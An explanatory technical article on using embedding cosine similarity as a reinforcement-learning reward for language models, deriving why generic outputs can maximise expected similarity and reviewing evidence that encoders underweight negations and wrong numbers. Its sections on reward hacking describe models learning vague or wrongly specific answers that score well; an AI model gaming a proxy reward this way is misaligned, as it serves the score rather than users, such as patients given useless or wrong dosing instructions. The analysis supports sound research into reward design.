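# Embedding similarity as a reward: why generic outputs score well and what the score misses

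## What a similarity reward is and why it is used

A similarity reward is an automatic grade for a language model's output, based on how close it is in meaning to a reference output. The reference is an answer to the same task written by a person or a stronger model. A separate neural network, the encoder, turns each text into a list of numbers, and the closeness of the two lists determines the grade. Researchers have long used such grades to compare finished systems, especially in machine translation. They also use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces outputs, gets a score for each, and shifts towards those that scored well.

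Recent uses of similarity rewards vary. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one to train a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) describes a reward for computer programs that includes closeness to a reference program. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, Plashchinsky (2025) rewarded small models for closeness to a larger model's answers.

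### From two texts to one number

The encoder splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token that depends on the words around it. It then pools the token vectors into a single vector, the text's embedding, which is the same size for a short instruction as for a long paragraph. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) pools by averaging the token vectors.

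Averaging token vectors works badly on its own. Reimers and Gurevych averaged the token vectors from BERT, a general-purpose text network, and checked whether sentence pairs that people had rated as similar came out close together. The rank correlation between closeness and the ratings averaged 0.55 over seven test sets. It rose to 0.75 after they trained the network further on about a million sentence pairs, labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. What counts as close therefore depends heavily on the encoder's training data, and two encoders can score the same pair of texts differently.

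The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator of cosine similarity is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. For example, with two entries instead of several hundred, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

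Designers often reshape this number first. In the Tibetan study, Zhang and colleagues set the reward to zero for any cosine s at or below a threshold τ and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1 with (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Plashchinsky sets negative cosines to zero and raises the others to the fourth power. Raising a score to a power above 1, which is called sharpening, shrinks middling scores more than high ones. At the fourth power, 0.9 becomes about 0.66 and 0.5 becomes about 0.06.

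The formula does not include the prompt, which affects the score only through the reference output. The calculation therefore does not check whether the model used the prompt.

### From a score to a training signal

A model's output is a sequence of discrete words, so a developer cannot directly backpropagate the score through the model. In reinforcement learning, the model instead samples several outputs for a prompt, the encoder scores each one against the reference, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. The encoder normally stays frozen during training.

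Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. One is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between sampling outputs and updating the model. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. PPO clips the objective to remove the incentive for large changes to the model in a single update. When developers apply it to language models, they usually train a second network, the value model, to predict the expected reward, and they judge each output by whether its reward is above or below that prediction.

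Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model and samples a group of outputs for the same prompt. Each output's advantage, the amount by which training should favour it, is its reward r minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation)

This normalisation matters for similarity rewards in particular. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the advantages. A score that places every output in a narrow range can therefore still drive training, because the division widens the differences. If the outputs differ only by noise, the division amplifies that too. Sharpening still has an effect after the division because it changes the relative spacing of the scores, not just their scale. A vague output can become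 more likely under GRPO even with a low score, as long as it scores above the average of the model's other attempts at the same prompt.

### Three families of score

Papers in this literature use the word "semantic" for quite different calculations. The Tibetan study uses it for the cosine similarity between whole texts. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses it for a token-matching score. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) use it for a model they trained on human ratings.

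**Whole-text cosine** is the calculation above, which uses one embedding per text and measures the angle between them. The encoder processes each text separately, so the method needs very little compute. Reimers and Gurevych reported that finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours when BERT processed every pair jointly, and about 5 seconds with separate embeddings. But joint processing allows a word-by-word comparison, and on arguments about topics absent from the training data, its correlation was about 7 points higher than that of separate embeddings.

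**Token matching** keeps one vector per token. Its best-known form is BERTScore, from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*. For every token in the reference, the method finds the most similar token in the output by cosine similarity, and the average of those best matches is the recall R. The same procedure starting from the output's tokens gives the precision P. The final score combines the two:

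F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Raw BERTScore values fall in a narrow range, so the BERTScore paper offers a rescaled version that uses the average score of randomly paired sentences as its zero point. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read without changing how systems rank. The standard average gives every token the same weight, so a preposition counts as much as a dosage. The paper also offers a version that gives rare words more weight.

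**Learned metrics** are models trained to predict human quality ratings from an output and a reference. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) built *BLEURT* by training BERT on about 6.5 million artificially damaged or paraphrased Wikipedia sentences, then fitting it to human ratings of translations. BLEURT processes the reference and the output together. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) scores a translation using the source sentence as well as the reference. One version of COMET predicts ratings directly. Another learns a space in which better translations lie nearer to the source and the reference, and scores by distance in that space. This distance-based version overlaps with the first family of metrics, but differs in being trained on human judgements.

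A result about one family of metrics may not hold for the others. For example, a whole-text embedding combines a wrong number with the rest of the sentence in a single vector, while token matching compares the number with individual tokens in the other text. A learned metric could in principle give the error a lot of weight if the human raters it was trained on did.

Li and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO under different rewards and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. Before training, 53% of the model's answers got a 4 or a 5. The share fell to 48% after training on BERTScore and to 41% after training on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. It rose to 71% after training on PrefBERT, a learned metric that the team built. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge and is known to favour longer answers, but the gap between BERTScore and PrefBERT is large. The comparison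 did not include cosine similarity between whole-text embeddings, so it doesn't show how well that kind of reward works.

### Why designers choose them

The simplest reward is exact match, which gives 1 if the output equals the reference and 0 otherwise. It suits arithmetic, but on open-ended tasks almost no output equals the reference. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that in GRPO, when all or none of the samples in a group are correct, every advantage is zero and the reward supplies no gradient. A group of eight decent translations therefore teaches the model nothing if none matches the reference word for word, just as a group of eight bad ones would.

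A graded score fills that gap by giving partial credit to near misses. Plashchinsky's main argument for the method is that this makes the signal denser. The advantage depends on the task, though. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) compares two rewards for predicting the next stretch of a text, one based on exact match and the other on the cosine between the network's internal vectors for the predicted and the true continuation. Exact match scored slightly higher on average across 12 long-document tasks, 18.0 against 17.5, probably because short continuations are sometimes exactly right, which is rarely true of a paragraph of advice.

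Word overlap also gives graded scores and takes even less compute, but it handles paraphrase badly. BLEU, the traditional measure in machine translation, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with the reference. The BERTScore paper points out that for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same thing as the reference. In the Tibetan study, Zhang and colleagues make a similar criticism of supervised fine-tuning, the standard alternative to reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the reference token by token, and they argue that when data are scarce this forces the model to imitate surface wording and overwrites abilities it already had. A reward for meaning would let the model choose its own wording.

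People could judge meaning better than any of these formulas, but Sellam and colleagues observe that they are slow and expensive, and reinforcement learning needs many judgements. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions, so a single pass over the pool would take more than nine million scores. A large language model can replace the human judge, but Li and colleagues consider this computationally heavy because every prompt needs several generations and each must be judged. They developed PrefBERT, a model with 150 million parameters, to reduce that computation. Using an off-the-shelf encoder also removes the need for ratings.

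### The proxy and the true objective

These are practical reasons for using a similarity score, but they don't establish that the designer wants outputs close to the reference. The score is a measurable proxy for the true objective, which is what the output should achieve. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true reward, and shows that this condition rarely holds. If a model could adopt any behaviour, two rewards that rank behaviours differently would meet the condition only if one of them were constant.

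*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before training. A proxy has to track the true reward on the outputs of that policy, but may diverge without limit on outputs the policy rarely or never produces. Reward hacking occurs when the optimised model ends up with less true reward than the base policy had. This matters for metrics that are trusted because they agree with human ratings, since the agreement holds for the kind of output that people rated and optimisation can move a model towards other kinds.

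Reward hacking, in the looser sense, means gaining reward in any way that does not serve the true objective, even if the model ends up no worse than it began. This sense fits similarity rewards better, because a model that learns to answer vaguely may have been just as unhelpful before. Designers anticipate some reward hacking. The encoder in the Tibetan study is multilingual, so an answer that mixes languages might still score well, and Zhang and colleagues added a separate check on the script to prevent this.

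Suppose a model writes instructions for patients, and the reference output is "Take 5 mg once daily with food". The output "Take this medicine as your doctor directs" contains nothing false, but it is useless because it would suit almost any prescription and gives neither the dose nor the timing. The output "Take 50 mg once daily with food" differs from the reference by only one word, but that word makes it a tenfold overdose. Exact match would give both outputs zero, but it would also give zero to "One 5 mg dose a day, at a meal", which is fine. A similarity reward can credit this good paraphrase only by rewarding closeness to the reference, and both bad outputs are also close to it in some respect. As a result, a generic output can earn reward because it roughly fits many cases, and a specific output can break a constraint without losing much reward.

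## Theory: why a generic answer can maximise expected similarity

When a model is uncertain about the right answer, an output whose embedding lies in the middle of the possible answers has a higher expected cosine similarity to the right answer than any one of them does. This follows from the definition of the reward, so it can happen even when the training algorithm and the encoder work correctly.

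### The best output under uncertainty

Suppose a model has read a prompt but cannot tell which of K references, r₁ to r_K, applies, and that reference i has probability p_i. Scaling every embedding to length 1 leaves the cosines unchanged and turns each cosine into a plain dot product. An output with embedding u then has the expected score

p₁(u · r₁) + … + p_K(u · r_K) = u · (p₁r₁ + … + p_K r_K) = u · m

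Here m is the mean embedding, the average of the reference embeddings weighted by their probabilities. The dot product u · m equals the length of m, written ‖m‖, times the cosine of the angle between u and m. It therefore reaches its maximum, ‖m‖, when u points in the same direction as m.

The square of that length, ‖m‖², is the average cosine between two references drawn independently from the model's probability distribution. A model that picks one possible answer at random, in proportion to its probability, therefore scores ‖m‖² on average. An output in the direction of m averages ‖m‖, which is higher because ‖m‖ is below 1 whenever the references differ. If ‖m‖ is 0.8, the random pick averages 0.64 and the output in the direction of m averages 0.8.

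Converting cosine to distance gives the same result in a more familiar form. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) notes that for vectors of length 1, one minus the cosine is half the squared straight-line distance. Maximising expected cosine therefore means minimising expected squared error, and the best guess under squared error is the average.

### A worked example

Take four equally likely references, each telling the patient to take a different dose of the same medicine. Each embedding has a part that all four share and a part of its own:

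r_i = a·q + √(1 − a²)·s_i

The vectors q and s₁ to s₄ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the shared part. Any two different references then have a cosine similarity of a², which is 0.49 if a = 0.7.

| Output | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random specific guess | 1 | 0.49 | 0.6175 |
| Generic output at q | – | – | 0.70 |
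| Output in the direction of m | – | – | 0.786 |

The generic output at q contains only what the references share, so it scores 0.70 whichever dose is correct. The mean direction scores higher because it also contains a little of each dose. The mean vector's squared length is a² + (1 − a²)/4 = 0.6175, which equals the random guess's average score, as the general result requires. A text that listed all four doses might land closer to the mean direction than a text that named none. Each dose contributes less to the mean as the number of possible answers grows. With 100 references, the mean direction scores 0.704, barely more than q, and a random guess averages 0.495.

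A model may also have a favourite among the candidates. Let g be the score of a right guess, w the score of a wrong one, and c the score of the generic output. A guess that is right with probability p averages pg + (1 − p)w, so it beats the generic output if

p > (c − w) / (g − w)

This formula holds for any score, including BERTScore and learned metrics, provided g, w and c are averages. In the example, the formula gives a/(1 + a), or about 0.41, so a model that is 35% sure of the dose gets more reward for leaving it out.

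There is no such threshold against the mean direction, which scores at least as well on average as every alternative at any level of confidence. But as confidence in one answer grows, the mean direction moves toward that answer. If one dose has a probability of 0.9 and the other three share the rest, naming the likely dose gives an average similarity of 0.949, and the mean direction gives 0.951. The mean direction then has a cosine of 0.998 with the likely reference, so it is nearly the same as the specific answer.

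Leaving out the dose is sometimes better than guessing, because a wrong dose can be dangerous. Suppose the designer values a right dose at 1, a vague answer at 0 and a wrong dose at −L. Guessing is then worthwhile if p exceeds L/(1 + L). This matches the similarity reward's threshold only if L = a, so the reward in effect penalises a wrong dose 0.7 times as much as it rewards a right one. That penalty comes from the geometry of the embeddings and is the same for a tenfold overdose as for a poor headline.

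### What sharpening and cutoffs change

Raising the cosine to the power k gives a right guess a score of 1, a wrong guess a^(2k) and the generic output a^k. The break-even becomes a^k/(1 + a^k), which falls as k rises. A cutoff with rescaling, as in the Tibetan study, also lowers the break-even if the cutoff lies between the wrong guess's score and the generic output's score.

| Reward (a = 0.7) | Right guess | Wrong guess | Generic output | Break-even |
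|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 1 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Third power | 1 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Fourth power | 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Cutoff at 0.6, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both changes therefore make it easier for a specific guess to win. At the third power, a random guess among four doses still scores slightly below q (0.338 against 0.343), but at the fourth it scores higher (0.293 against 0.240). The mean direction still scores well above the random guess at both powers, with 0.485 at the third and 0.381 at the fourth.

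A cutoff below 0.49 doesn't change the break-even, because it shifts and rescales all three scores in the same way. A cutoff of 0.7 or above removes the generic output's reward entirely, but it also gives zero to any accurate paraphrase that scores 0.7 or less. A strict enough cutoff makes the reward sparse again, which similarity rewards are meant to avoid.

Sharpening helps specific guesses because a power above 1 is a convex function, which rewards variance. *Iteration 7. Pause and analysis* (2024), a competitor's notes from a prompt-recovery contest, observes that if two sets of cosines have the same mean, the more spread-out set has the higher sharpened score. An output that always scores 0.7 has a cubed score of 0.343. An output that scores 1.0 half the time and 0.4 the other half has the same average cosine, but its cubed scores average 0.532.

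Sharpening discourages vague answers by favouring riskier guesses, which is not the same as rewarding accuracy. At the fourth power, a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right scores higher on average than the vague instruction, even though four patients in five would get the wrong dose. In the terms used above, the implied penalty for a wrong dose falls from 0.7 to 0.24. Whether sharpening is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

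The embeddings of real texts are also not neatly perpendicular. Yüksel, in *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces*, lists the cubed cosine similarity of several texts to the instruction "Convert this text into a sea shanty". A near-verbatim copy scored 0.97, "Make this text better" scored 0.62, and "Convert this text into rap format" scored 0.59. With the rap instruction as the wrong guess, the break-even is only about 7%, because a wrong guess of the right general kind scores almost as high as the vague one. The list contains no guesses about unrelated tasks, which would presumably score lower and raise the break-even. A generic output's advantage thus depends on how far a typical wrong guess is from the reference.

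### Why the shared component is large in practice

A generic answer can have high expected similarity only if the mean embedding of the possible references is long, which requires their embeddings to point in broadly similar directions. They do so partly because references for a single task usually share a subject and a format, and partly because many encoders place all texts in a narrow part of the space, a property called anisotropy.

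*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measures the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in three language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The average would be 0 if the word vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from the second layer to the eighth and close to 1 in the last layer, where cosine similarity barely distinguishes two random words.

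Those are word vectors from general-purpose networks, whereas a similarity reward normally uses whole-text embeddings from an encoder trained for comparison. In a more relevant study, *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) averaged the embeddings of 100,000 English Wikipedia sentences for each of many encoders. They found that the mean was often long and nearly the same across languages and prompts. Since the embeddings have length 1, the mean's length is the highest average score that one fixed output could get against those sentences.

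| Encoder | Length of mean embedding | Average cosine of two random sentences | Break-even for a specific guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Ren and colleagues measured the lengths, and the other two columns are calculated from them. The average cosine is the square of the length. The break-even assumes that some text lies exactly in the mean direction and that a wrong guess scores as much as a random sentence. On these assumptions the choice of encoder matters a lot, and a hedge gains much less with MiniLM-L6 than with e5-large-instruct. The list is not representative, because the team deliberately added encoders with long means after its early results. But references for one narrow task should resemble each other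 more than random Wikipedia sentences do, so their mean should usually be longer than those listed.

Embedding-similarity rewards for code probably have the same problem. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that code models are also anisotropic and therefore treats raw cosine as unreliable. One of its two measures is the length of the mean vector divided by the average vector length, which equals ‖m‖ for unit vectors.

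Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, gives a more favourable picture of cosine. He compared it with 18 other parameter-free measures on 19 encoders, using sentence pairs with known labels. The best alternative improved the rank correlation with the labels by only 0.001 on average on the ten encoders whose variance was spread evenly across directions, and by 0.055 on the nine where a few directions dominated. Nearly all the encoders trained for similarity were in the evenly spread group, so for these cosine is a sensible way to rank sentence pairs.

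However, an encoder can rank sentence pairs well and still reward hedging, because its mean embedding can still be long. Variance measures how embeddings scatter around their mean, and they can scatter evenly even when that mean is far from zero. Parupudi found no gain from replacing cosine on BGE-base, yet Ren and colleagues measured a mean of length 0.59 for version 1.5 of that encoder.

### Texts that are close to many others

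The geometry also produces hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other points. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) counted how often each of 10,000 random points was among the five nearest neighbours of another. The rank correlation between this count and a point's distance from the mean was −0.02 in 3 dimensions and −0.87 in 100, so in 100 dimensions the hubs tended to be the points near the mean. A point near the mean is closer to the others on average in any number of dimensions. For normally distributed data, the paper proves that this advantage grows with the number of dimensions once that number is large enough.

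Real data usually form clusters, and across 50 real data sets hubs tended to lie near the centre of their own cluster. In 2,000 film reviews compared by cosine, the count had a correlation of −0.60 with distance from the overall mean and −0.74 with distance from the nearest cluster's mean. These were word-count vectors, not neural embeddings, but the pattern suggests that a successful hedge can still depend on the prompt. When the prompt calls for a dosing instruction, a model that can distinguish dosing instructions from side-effect warnings does best with a typical dosing instruction, because m averages only the references that are still possible given the prompt. An output that ignores the prompt is the extreme case, in which m averages the references for the whole task.

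Radovanović and colleagues found an exception for cosine on normally distributed data, where hubs did not appear. This fits the derivation, since those data are centred on zero, so no direction is closer to the rest than any other. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) also reports an objection that high dimension alone does not create hubs, but sharp changes in the density of the data can.

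It is less certain how many texts can have the same hub as their nearest neighbour. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) derives conditions under which one central vector is the nearest neighbour of almost every text by cosine. Those conditions become harder to meet as the collection grows and as the variance concentrates in fewer directions. The paper adds that real texts form separate clusters by topic. But a generic output can earn reward under much weaker conditions. It only has to be closer to the references on average than the model's specific guesses are, even if it is not the closest text to any of them.

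### The dispute over what cosine measures

Some researchers doubt that cosine similarity measures similarity of meaning. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models of the kind used to recommend films. Such a model learns a vector for each user and each item and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Under one common training objective, multiplying a coordinate by 10 in every user vector and dividing it by 10 in every item vector leaves all predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items. For example, the item vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71, which falls to 0.10 after dividing the first coordinate by 10. In an extreme case, the researchers could give every pair of different items a cosine of zero without changing the model's predictions.

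*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* replies to Steck and colleagues that the problem comes from training on one measure and evaluating on another, and that it disappears if the vectors are kept at length 1 throughout. Steck and colleagues also say that cosine itself is not the underlying cause, and they propose training with cosine directly as one remedy. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but their analysis and experiments cover only linear models. Their criticism should mostly not apply to encoders trained with cosine on normalised vectors.

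*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compares several embeddings of the same sentence from one network, such as the average of the token vectors and the vector of a special summary token. In two networks, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, these two embeddings were almost perpendicular but performed about equally well on a benchmark of 216 linguistic tasks. In RoBERTa they were close together but performed very differently. Cosine therefore did not show which embeddings held the same information. This is a reason not to read too much into a cosine, but it does not test cosine as a reward, because the networks were not tuned for similarity and a reward would compare two texts embedded by the same method.

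Word frequency can also distort cosine similarity. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosines between BERT's word vectors understate the similarity of common words compared with human judgements. This matters most for token matching, which relies on such cosines.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, give a more positive account of cosine similarity. They rotate embeddings onto interpretable axes and treat the cosine as the sum of the similarities along each axis. On this interpretation, a vague instruction that omits the dose still scores on the axes that all the references share, such as "medical" or "instruction", but misses the similarity that the dose would add.

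The argument that a hedged answer can maximise expected similarity holds whichever side of this dispute is right. It relies only on the score being a cosine, so it would apply even to an encoder that represented meaning perfectly. The dispute matters more for errors in specific answers, where the question is whether a small angle indicates a small difference in meaning.

### Conditions the result depends on

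There may be no text whose embedding lies exactly at the mean. Yüksel looked for texts with the highest average similarity to a diverse pool of instructions, and found that vague ones such as "Make this text better" often did better than specific ones. Natural sentences could get fairly close to the centre of the pool, but a search that chose tokens one at a time found a nonsense string with a higher average similarity than any of them. A fluent, vague answer will therefore usually score below the theoretical maximum.

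The result also requires uncertainty about the reference. If the prompt settles the answer and the model can work it out, only one reference is possible, m is that reference, and a generic output can only lower the score. The relevant uncertainty is what remains for the model, so a weak model may do best by hedging on a prompt that a stronger one would answer exactly. Uncertainty about wording is a milder case. If the possible references are all paraphrases of "Take 5 mg once daily with food", their mean should lie close to all of them, and a plain statement of the dose is the hedge. Hedging becomes a problem when the possible references disagree about something that matters.

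Under GRPO, a hedge still gets a higher advantage than a wrong guess, even though each output is scored relative to its group. In the dosing example, suppose a group of eight outputs has one right dose, one generic output at q and six wrong doses. Their average score is 0.58. The right dose gets an advantage of about 2.4, the generic output 0.7 and each wrong dose −0.5, so training makes both the right dose and the generic output more likely. If the group has seven wrong doses and no right one, the generic output's advantage rises to 2.6, which is more than the right dose got in the first group, because the standard deviation is smaller.

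Subtracting the group's average doesn't change the gap between 0.70 and 0.49. Removing the gap requires a correction that differs between outputs, such as subtracting each output's similarity to mismatched references.

### Similarity as a hackable proxy

In the dosing example, similarity is a hackable proxy in the sense that Skalse and colleagues define. If the true reward is 1 for the right dose and 0 for anything else, a model that guesses among the four doses averages a true reward of 0.25 and a similarity of 0.6175. Switching to the generic output raises its similarity to 0.70 and lowers its true reward to 0.

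Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, giving vague answers instead of guessing counts as reward hacking if the base model guessed, but not if its answers were already vague. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking, because training may never reach the harmful behaviour, and they worry less about complex behaviours that optimisation is unlikely to find. This difficulty offers little protection against generic answers, because they are simple, they work for many prompts at once, and language models produce plenty of vague text before any reward training.

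They also proved that ruling out low-scoring behaviour is not enough to make a proxy safe. Even among policies close to the best proxy score, two non-constant rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. Other restrictions on behaviour can work. In the dosing example, if every output had to name exactly one dose, the average similarity would be 0.49 + 0.51p, where p is the probability of naming the right one. Similarity would then rank policies by their accuracy. But this requires every wrong dose to be equally far from the reference. If an encoder places 50 mg closer to 5 mg than it places 6 mg, and the designer considers a tenfold overdose much worse than a small one, similarity can again rise as the true reward falls.

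## Controlled tests: which errors the score fails to register

A similarity reward steers a model towards correct, specific answers only if harmful errors lower the score more than harmless rewording does. Researchers test this by changing one thing in a text, such as a number or the word "not", and measuring how much the score changes.

The easier version of such a test requires the faulty text to score below the text it came from, and the harder version requires it to score below an accurate paraphrase of that text. Many scores reliably pass only the easier version, but a reward has to pass the harder one, because a model's samples for one prompt differ in wording as well as in correctness.

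### How little one word can count

Simple arithmetic suggests why small edits are a problem. Suppose a text's embedding is the plain average of n token vectors, each of length 1, and an edit replaces one token. The average then moves by d/n, where d is the distance between the old and new token vectors. If the average has length ℓ, the cosine between the two versions of the text is at least

√(1 − (d / (nℓ))²)

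If d is 1 (the distance between two word vectors with a cosine of 0.5) and ℓ is 0.7, replacing one word in ten leaves a cosine of at least 0.990, and replacing one in twenty leaves at least 0.997. The formula doesn't include how much a word matters, so swapping "with" for "without" can lower the cosine no more than swapping two other words the same distance apart. An accurate paraphrase usually replaces several words and can lower it more.

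BERTScore, which matches individual tokens, is more sensitive under the same assumptions. One mismatched token in twenty can lower it by up to 0.025, compared with 0.003 for the pooled cosine.

Real encoders differ somewhat from this, because changing one word also changes the vectors of the words around it, and training can teach an encoder to react strongly to "not". How strongly encoders actually react has to be measured experimentally.

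### Polarity

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder. A long sentence from US federal regulations said that additional grant funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98, so the reversal scored higher than the harmless rewording. The team picked this single sentence to illustrate a known problem, so it does not show how common the problem is.

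Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured how often eight recent encoders place a sentence closer to its own negation than to another sentence. He took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and used a tool to negate the first sentence of each pair. The negation was closer than the other sentence in 99% of cases for pairs rated as very different, 52% for pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 23% for near-paraphrases, rated above 0.8. For example, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and a near-paraphrase had a human rating of 0.96, but the encoder bge-base gave that pair a cosine of 0.88 and gave the sentence and its negation 0.96.

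Encoders score a sentence and its negation at about 0.6, partly because of what they learn to imitate. On the rating scale that Cao used, 0.6 means that two texts are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. That score is defensible if similarity means sharing a topic and most details, but it is a poor basis for rewarding medical instructions.

Cao also showed that the vectors contain more information about negation than plain cosine uses. His adapter leaves the encoder unchanged and weights each coordinate of the embedding. The weight grows exponentially with how much the coordinate contributes, on average, to placing a paraphrase above a negation. He tested the adapter on SemAntoNeg, a benchmark in which the encoder has to find the one true paraphrase among three candidates full of negations and antonyms, so guessing would score 33%. The eight encoders averaged 59% with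 plain cosine and 74% after the adapter had learned from 200 examples. But weights that Cao had fitted to simple negations improved the average by only about 2 points, so the gains depended on the right kind of training examples. One large encoder, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, scored 82% without any adapter.

The scores do well on negation by the easier standard, which requires only that the average score keep falling as errors increase. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET and other metrics this way by adding increasing amounts of error to human-written outputs. Most metrics passed most tests, and the paper does not list negation as a blind spot for any of them.

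### Separating wording from meaning

In Cao's comparison, the negated sentence repeats nearly every word of the original and the paraphrase doesn't, so the two differ in wording as well as in meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, argues that this happens because people writing test examples negate a sentence by adding or swapping a word but paraphrase it by replacing most of its words. In his own texts, word overlap with the original (the number of distinct words in both texts divided by the number in either) was about 0.72 for a natural reversal and about 0.06 for a full rewrite. An encoder that registered only wording would wrongly score every such reversal as closer to the original than the rewrite.

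In a preprint dated August 2026, Frias studies "gates", software that compares two texts by cosine and acts according to a fixed cutoff. One gate checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing, and another checks whether a stored answer can be reused for a new question. Frias examines whether cosine measures the property that these decisions depend on.

To find out, he built a 2×2 design that varies meaning and wording separately. Each original text has four variants, one for each combination. For the instruction "Take the tablet with food", a set of variants could look like this (the example is an illustration and does not come from his data):

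| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Take the tablet with some food | Have a meal when you swallow the pill |
| Opposite decision | Take the tablet without food | Swallow the pill on an empty stomach |

One task was to tell whether two hypotheses were distinct, and the other was to tell whether a rewrite had preserved a constraint. Each task had ten original texts, giving ten pairs per cell and 80 pairs across both tasks. The pairs were constructed without using any encoder. Frias then scored them with nine configurations of seven encoders.

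He reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. A value of 1 is perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every opposite-meaning pair scores higher than every same-meaning pair. Because AUROC needs no cutoff, it also applies to rewards, where it is the probability that a good output scores higher than a bad one.

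| What the score had to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| High from low word overlap, with the decision held constant | 0.975–1.000 |
| Same from opposite decision, using only low-overlap agreements and high-overlap reversals | 0–0.040 |
| Same from opposite decision, with overlap held constant | 0.440–0.815 |
| Paraphrase from full reversal, both with high overlap, best two encoders | 0.79–0.90 |

Most of the encoders' apparent fault with negation disappears in the third row, which uses the balanced set of pairs. The second row tests the same encoders on pairs written the way people naturally write test sets. There the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, which on its own would suggest that the encoders have negation backwards. Frias also found that, with overlap held constant, a reversal moved the embedding further than an agreement did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

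The best two encoders, BGE and mxbai, separated paraphrases from reversals with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.895 on the first task, and 0.79 and 0.82 on the second. Some encoders therefore represent negation fairly well, but a badly built test set hides this.

A test set can also make the score look better than it is. Kersting and colleagues had a language model produce faithful and unfaithful rewrites of regulations. They told it to keep the faithful ones very close to the original wording and to contradict or radically distort the meaning in the others. The harmless edits in this test set were therefore the small ones, and a plain cosine search reached an area under the curve of 0.92.

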